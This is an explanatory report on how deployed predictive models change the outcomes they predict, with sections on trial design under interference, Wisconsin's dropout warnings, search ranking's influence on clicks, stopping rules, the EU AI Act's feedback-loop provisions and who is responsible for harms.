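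Comparing users with a holdout group gives the wrong result if the model also affects people in the holdout group, a problem researchers call interference. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs and a random half of them get an AI tool for writing applications. The users get 12 of the jobs and the others get 8, so the tool seems to raise a person's chance of getting a job by half. But if everyone had the tool, there would still be only 20 jobs, so the average chance would not rise. Interference can also hide harm. If a navigation app sends its users down a side street and jams it, drivers without the app get stuck there too, and the two groups may have equally slow journeys.

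One solution is to randomise whole groups, such as towns or schools, that have little effect on each other. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes for reasons unrelated to the model. The adjustment for this similarity uses the same calculation that reduced nine language models' votes to about 2.2 independent ones.

With 50 users in each group and a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of users in the same group, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05, or 3.45. The comparison of flagged students, which needed 2,500 in total, now needs 8,625, in about 173 schools with 50 flagged students each. The trial needs more schools, because adding students from the same schools would hardly help. At this correlation, even a very large school provides no more information than 20 independent students.

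Real trials are often smaller than this. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials that randomly assigned whole schools to use a dropout warning system or not. The larger had 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with the system, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. If one student in ten was flagged and the correlation within schools was 0.05, this trial had the statistical power of about 1,100 independent flagged students, less than half the number needed to detect a five-point change in graduation. Adjusting for each school's earlier results would reduce the shortfall.

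### Learning from records when there was no experiment

Many models are already in use everywhere, so their owners have only records of what happened while the model was in use. Suppose a bank's model predicts a default risk of 2 percentage points for every $1,000 of debt, and the actual rate is 3 points. Debt alone might cause all 3 points, or it might cause 1 point while the other 2 come from the high interest rates that the bank charges because of the prediction. Both explanations fit the records perfectly. If the bank switched to a model that predicted only 1 point per $1,000, a borrower with $10,000 of debt would have a 30% risk of default under the first explanation and a 20% risk under the second.

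The prediction's effect is hard to isolate because everyone with the same debt got the same prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) identifies three conditions under which researchers can still estimate a prediction's effect from records.

The first is that predictions contain some randomness, so similar borrowers get different predictions. In their simulations, a small amount of randomness was enough. They write that regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random, although the Mexican bank did this.

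The second condition is that the model is more complicated than the direct relationship between the borrower's details and the outcome. If the direct effect of debt on default is a straight line but the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the default rate must come from the predictions. The bank has to assume that the direct effect is a straight line, because its records can't confirm it.

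The third is that the model gives a few labels instead of a continuous score. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are almost identical, so a jump in defaults at the cutoff measures the effect of the label. Applying the result to borrowers far from the cutoff requires assuming that the label affects them by the same amount.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this by adding simulated effects to real census data. Under each of the three conditions, a model that used the old predictions as an input could forecast outcomes under a new model about as well as one trained on the new model's own data. When none of the conditions held, the forecasts were worse with the old predictions than without them.

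All of this requires a record of the predictions. A company should save the exact output people saw, because it can't reconstruct any random part of it later. The method also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else (no interference) and that people don't change their details in response to the model (no strategic adaptation). Estimating the influence from three successive versions of a model, as in the lending example, doesn't require individual predictions, but the estimate can include the effects of outside changes.

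### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each student to predict whether they would finish high school on time, and it ranked students well. About 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students whose scores were within one percentage point of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Students just on the high-risk side were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the system may have had no effect or may have helped students near the cutoff a lot. Farina and Perdomo used this jump to illustrate the effect of a cutoff, but it is less certain than their example suggests.

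Even a true gap of five points at the cutoff could overstate the benefit to high-risk students. If counsellors have limited time and move some of it from moderate-risk to high-risk students, the high-risk group could gain 2.5 points while the moderate-risk group loses 2.5. The gap would be the same if the high-risk group had gained five points and the moderate-risk group had lost none.

About two thirds of districts logged in regularly, but it is unclear what schools did with the warnings. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received, so an evaluator can't tell whether schools did too little or whether the help they gave didn't work.

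Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether a simpler model would have done as well. They trained one model on facts about schools and districts only, and another that also used individual details such as test scores. Each model ranked students by risk. Among the 11% ranked most at risk, 68% of the simpler model's group graduated, compared with 61% of the other's. If help raised the chance of graduating by five percentage points in either group, using either model would lead to roughly 220 more graduates in their test set of about 40,000 students, so the extra accuracy would produce no additional graduates. But the simpler model overlooks struggling students in good schools, and help might not work equally well for both groups.

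The state's scores could also have misdirected help in a way that an accuracy figure would not show. They were closer to the true graduation rates for non-white students than for white students. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, the average score was about 0.35 for white students and about 0.6 for non-white students. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have reached these white students sooner, although both groups were equally at risk.

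### How far a firm can shift behaviour

Regulators may want to know what a firm could do with its algorithm as well as what it has done. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of what a firm could do. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by switching from its current action to another available one. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. The result depends on which people, outcome and set of actions the investigator chooses.

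In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the arrangement of search results affects what users click. They were interested in the case where the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services and displaying its own prominently. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search results before the user saw them, and 85 volunteers used it for up to five months. The researchers analysed about 46,000 clicks, almost all on Google.

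Moving the top result down one place cut the share of searches in which people clicked on it from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the share by 27 points. If these volunteers are typical, Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is therefore at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where Google showed ads or shopping boxes, those and a one-place demotion together removed 66% of the top result's clicks.

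In every arrangement, whichever result was listed first got the most clicks. Anyone who judged the ranking by clicks could therefore conclude that any of these orders was right, much as the stable lending model looked best on its own data. Google's usual order seemed somewhat better than the others, because its first choice got more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice got when placed there.

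Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how an investigator could use these results. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those come when the site is in the top two results. If demotion and shopping boxes remove about 53% of these top-two visits, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. This calculation does not show whether the redirection harms shoppers.

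The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted, so the 46,000 clicks give a precise result for a small and unusual group. The experiment also assumed that changing one results page didn't affect how people used later ones. This is plausible for small changes that nobody noticed, but a search engine that always put worse results first might lose its users' trust and therefore some of its power.

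Other researchers used a similar extension to remove Google's AI summaries for a random group among more than 1,000 people. They report in ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, that over two weeks in early 2026 a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, while clicks on ads didn't change. The earlier observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found a click rate 47% lower on pages with summaries. The two studies counted clicks differently, but the experiment suggests that the summaries caused most of that gap.

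The experiment can't measure how the summaries affect the web itself. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found visible ads on just over half of the pages that summaries cited, so fewer clicks could eventually mean fewer good pages to cite. That would also affect the group without summaries, because they search the same web.

### What remains hard to measure

**Slow outcomes.** Wisconsin's schools mainly used scores from eighth grade, more than four years before students were due to graduate. By 2021, researchers had both scores and outcomes for only four cohorts of students. Evaluators can measure an early sign such as attendance instead, but the trial in 73 schools found that absence fell but grades did not improve.

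Cui and colleagues could study how an AI tool affected cover letters on Freelancer.com because they had three months of applications from before its launch. Nobody can collect such baseline data once a tool is in use everywhere. A holdout group without access to the tool may not help either if its members use a competitor's chatbot, because the comparison then measures only the difference between two products.

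**Many models at once.** Suppose two hospital alerts would each save four lives a year alone but only five together, because they mostly flag the same patients. A trial that switched off either alert while the other kept running would measure a benefit of only one life a year. A hospital that relied on both trials might drop both alerts, expecting to lose two lives a year, and lose five. To avoid this, it would have to compare four groups of wards, with neither alert, only the first, only the second, and both. With ten models, there are 1,024 combinations.

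**Access.** A search company can keep a holdout group for years and see every page it shows. Outsiders have to build their own tools, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* describes substantial engineering work to get one 40-day snapshot. The researchers also couldn't see what Google's system had read when it wrote each summary. They captured the cited pages hours or days later, after weather forecasts had changed, so they could confirm only 48% of claims in the category that included weather. Many of the other claims may have matched the pages as Google's system originally read them. The researchers ask companies to give independent auditors structured access to the data, which would make such measurement errors easier to avoid.

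## Choosing safeguards and assigning responsibility

A safeguard has to act on the part of the loop that causes the harm. The lender in the retraining example ended up with a gap of 53 points between the two groups' repayment rates, compared with 40 points without a model. If the lender had never retrained its first model, the gap would still have been 50 points, because the first model's loan terms caused most of the widening. If the lender had kept retraining but halved the influence of predictions on loan terms, the gap would have been about 46 points.

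| What to change | When it helps | What it costs | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | The model's decisions hide some outcomes | Losses on cases chosen at random | Extra weight on a neglected group's records also magnifies the mistakes in them |
| Training rule | Retraining amplifies an error | Slower response to real changes | The model settles on a version that serves a minority badly |
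| Decision taken | The prediction is accurate but the response to it does harm | Lost profit or staff time | A bank that can't charge risky borrowers more may refuse them altogether |
| Scale of use | Each use is harmless but the total is not | Some people miss a benefit | Users switch to a competitor that has no limit |
| Whether to deploy | No other change reduces the harm enough | Everything the model does well | The old practice may be worse |

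Finding out whether a safeguard is necessary can itself do harm. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method that can tell whether a model or an outside event caused a change in the data, but it requires deliberately misclassifying some cases, so a cancer clinic could not use it, although a music service could.

Human review is a popular safeguard, but it fails if reviewers fear the consequences of disagreeing with the model. NarxCare, an American program, gives doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform doctors' decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some of them police can see its data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and that some patients in chronic pain struggle to get their medication. Showing reviewers an explanation of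 each score doesn't reliably help, because explanations sometimes make people trust a model too much.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have paid for a model and built their work around it can usually find a reason to keep it. The owner should therefore decide before release what would make them withdraw it. Chicago's police had used gunfire detectors for about eight years before the 2024 evaluation linked them to slower emergency responses.

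A similar city could install sensors in a random half of its police districts and adopt this rule, in which all the numbers are invented:

- **Quantity watched:** how much longer officers take to reach urgent calls unrelated to gunfire in districts with sensors than in districts without them, after subtracting any difference that existed before.
- **Threshold:** one minute.
- **Waiting time:** two months in a row above the threshold.
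- **Person in charge:** the head of the emergency call centre, who didn't buy the system and can suspend the alerts without asking the police.

Suppose chance makes the monthly figure vary with a standard deviation of half a minute. If the sensors cause no delay, the figure will still exceed one minute in about 2% of months. A rule that acted on a single month would have a 42% chance of suspending this harmless system within two years. Waiting for a second month reduces that chance to about 1%, but it also lets real delays continue for longer:

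| True delay | Average time until the rule acts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 46 months |
| 1 minute | 6 months |
| 1.5 minutes | 2.6 months |

If the city can't accept nearly four years of half-minute delays, it needs either a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms, or a more precise measurement. It should also check whether the alerts save gunshot victims, because suspending them could lead to deaths.

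Withdrawal can't undo all of the system's effects. If the true delay were 1.5 minutes and there were 200 urgent calls a day, about 16,000 callers would have waited longer before the rule triggered withdrawal. Arrests that followed alerts would stay on people's records, and crimes that officers found while answering alerts would stay in the data used to direct later patrols.

Some losses are much worse because they are hard to reverse. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes a self-learning system that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to look for errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. It gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. The scandal affected at least 35,000 parents. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums, which led to poverty, divorce and loss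 of custody. Since a refund can't undo years of family separation, the owner of a system that could cause such harm should use it on few people at first and stop at the first serious sign of harm, even if that means more false alarms.

The owner also needs a workable alternative if the model is withdrawn. By then, doctors may have lost skills, and opinions that a feed has changed may not change back.

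### Using a model's influence for good

Stopping rules deal with influence that nobody wants, but some people want to use a model's influence deliberately. Fybish and Susnjak report that Khosrowi calls this the appraisal view, as opposed to the mitigation view, which counteracts the influence by accounting for people's reactions. A hypothetical epidemic shows why neither view is satisfactory.

Suppose there would be 60,000 cases if nobody reacted to the official forecast, but fear leads people to prevent five cases for every ten forecast. A forecast of 40,000 would then prevent 20,000 cases and leave 40,000, so it would come true. This is the mitigation view's answer. It is honest, but it prevents less illness than a forecast of 80,000, which would prevent 40,000 cases and leave only 20,000.

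The exaggeration is hard to repeat. Suppose people notice that the forecast was four times too high and react half as strongly from then on. The accurate forecast for the next epidemic is then 48,000 cases instead of 40,000. The exaggeration prevented 20,000 extra cases once, but each later epidemic has 8,000 more, so after three of them it has caused more cases than it prevented. Even an honest agency can lose trust this way, because people may think a warning was wrong when it worked.

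The agency could avoid the choice by publishing one figure for what happens if nobody changes their behaviour and another for what happens if most people stay at home. That is honest and may still persuade people. But a lender can't avoid the choice. It has to charge some interest rate, and every rate affects the borrower, so someone has to decide which effects are acceptable.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that this is a political decision for the people with a stake in the model, not for technicians. They want organisations to judge a model against their current practice instead of an ideal. One system for reducing pretrial detention succeeded by this standard because it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than the court service's existing rule. To make the comparison, an organisation also has to describe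 its current practice, which can be embarrassing.

This is sensible, but they also define a good model as one that has the effects its institution intends. Starbucks's scheduling software was meant to save money, so it would have passed that test if the company alone had chosen the goal. The workers with unpredictable hours needed a say in that goal too. For a public agency, elected officials should set the goal openly, and the people the model affects should be able to challenge both the goal and the results.

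### What European law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has an explicit rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops that remain.

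Nobody has to comply with this duty yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. The table also covers the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15: feedback loops | Providers, meaning companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Models that don't keep learning; harm without biased outputs; most navigation apps |
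| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring after release | Providers of high-risk systems | Not postponed by name, but has little practical effect yet | Sensitive operational data from police; effects outside the Act's own requirements |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35: systemic risks | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force | Smaller services; ordinary lenders, employers, hospitals and police |

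The feedback rule covers only systems that keep learning, so a vendor that retrains a hiring model once a year might argue that each version is a new product and falls outside the rule. The Act's general robustness requirement might cover some of the feedback loops that the rule leaves out, since *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the reasons a model's data can change after release.

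Existing products also get an exemption. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring model in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without complying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment leaves unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change, which matters for feedback loops that work through retraining.

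The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems, which could help to reveal hidden loops. But the monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which are among the postponed rules. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

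Providers must also report serious incidents, which the Act's preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A gradual loss of skill or variety would rarely qualify.

An organisation that uses someone else's system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. The amendment allows this only under strict safeguards and explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

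The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring platforms to study second-order effects. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, how their services and algorithms might harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or users' well-being, among other things. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing their recommendation algorithms. The platforms write these assessments themselves, although independent auditors check whether the platforms comply. When AI is built into such a platform, supervision under the AI Act also starts from these assessments.

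Officially, the delay is partly because technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Critics disagree about how the extra time should be used. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely bought time. Deman thinks the Act has a gap in dealing with bias that emerges only in use. Both could be right, since a law can require a lot of paperwork before release and still fail to address what happens afterwards.

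### Harm that no single firm caused

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's action, but this test works badly when many parties cause a harm together. In the example of the ten employers, their shared model wrongly rejects the same 20% of good candidates. If any one employer switched to its own recruiters, with an equal but independent error rate, the proportion of good candidates rejected by all ten would fall from 20% to 4%. Each employer could therefore have prevented 80% of the harm, so their shares of responsibility add up to 800%. On a side road jammed by a navigation app, removing any one driver changes almost nothing, so the drivers' shares add up to roughly zero.

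It makes sense to assign duties according to what each party can see and change. The vendor of a hiring model can count the applicants whom all its clients reject, while each employer sees only its own decisions. A navigation company can spread drivers across different roads. A bank that buys credit scores sets the interest rate and holds the repayment records, so it should measure how the rate affects borrowers.

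Public bodies that use models should record what they do with each prediction, which Wisconsin's education department didn't do systematically. As regulators, public bodies can compare rival vendors' models, and they can collect data before a tool spreads, when no single company has much reason to.

Without clear duties, each party can leave problems to the other. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that drastically cut people's hours of care and made errors affecting more than 19% of those in the programme. People kept complaining, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

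The main objection is that remote effects are too uncertain to attribute to anyone. The Mexican regulators' guess about interest rates and the surprising effect of AI evaluation on women's job applications show how easily people get such effects wrong. A law that punished companies for predicted third-order effects would often punish the wrong companies and could discourage useful models. Hoffmann's own study counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm.

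That is a strong argument against making companies pay for every distant consequence, but only a weak argument against requiring them to measure consequences. A company can measure effects it didn't foresee, and uncertainty about those effects is the reason to require measurement. Compensation could then depend on evidence, such as a comparison with a holdout group, and on whether the company kept using the model after seeing the result. The cost of measurement is a fair concern for a small employer, which could never run a trial with thousands of people. The vendor could instead run one trial across all its clients, and the duty to measure could grow with the number of people a model affects, as online platforms' duties grow with their number of users.

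It would still be unclear who is responsible for some harms. If the web slowly fills with old model output, no developer can clean it up alone, and a later model's mistakes may come from text that dozens of companies' models produced. Public bodies could at least pay for an archive of human writing and for regular measurements of what has changed.
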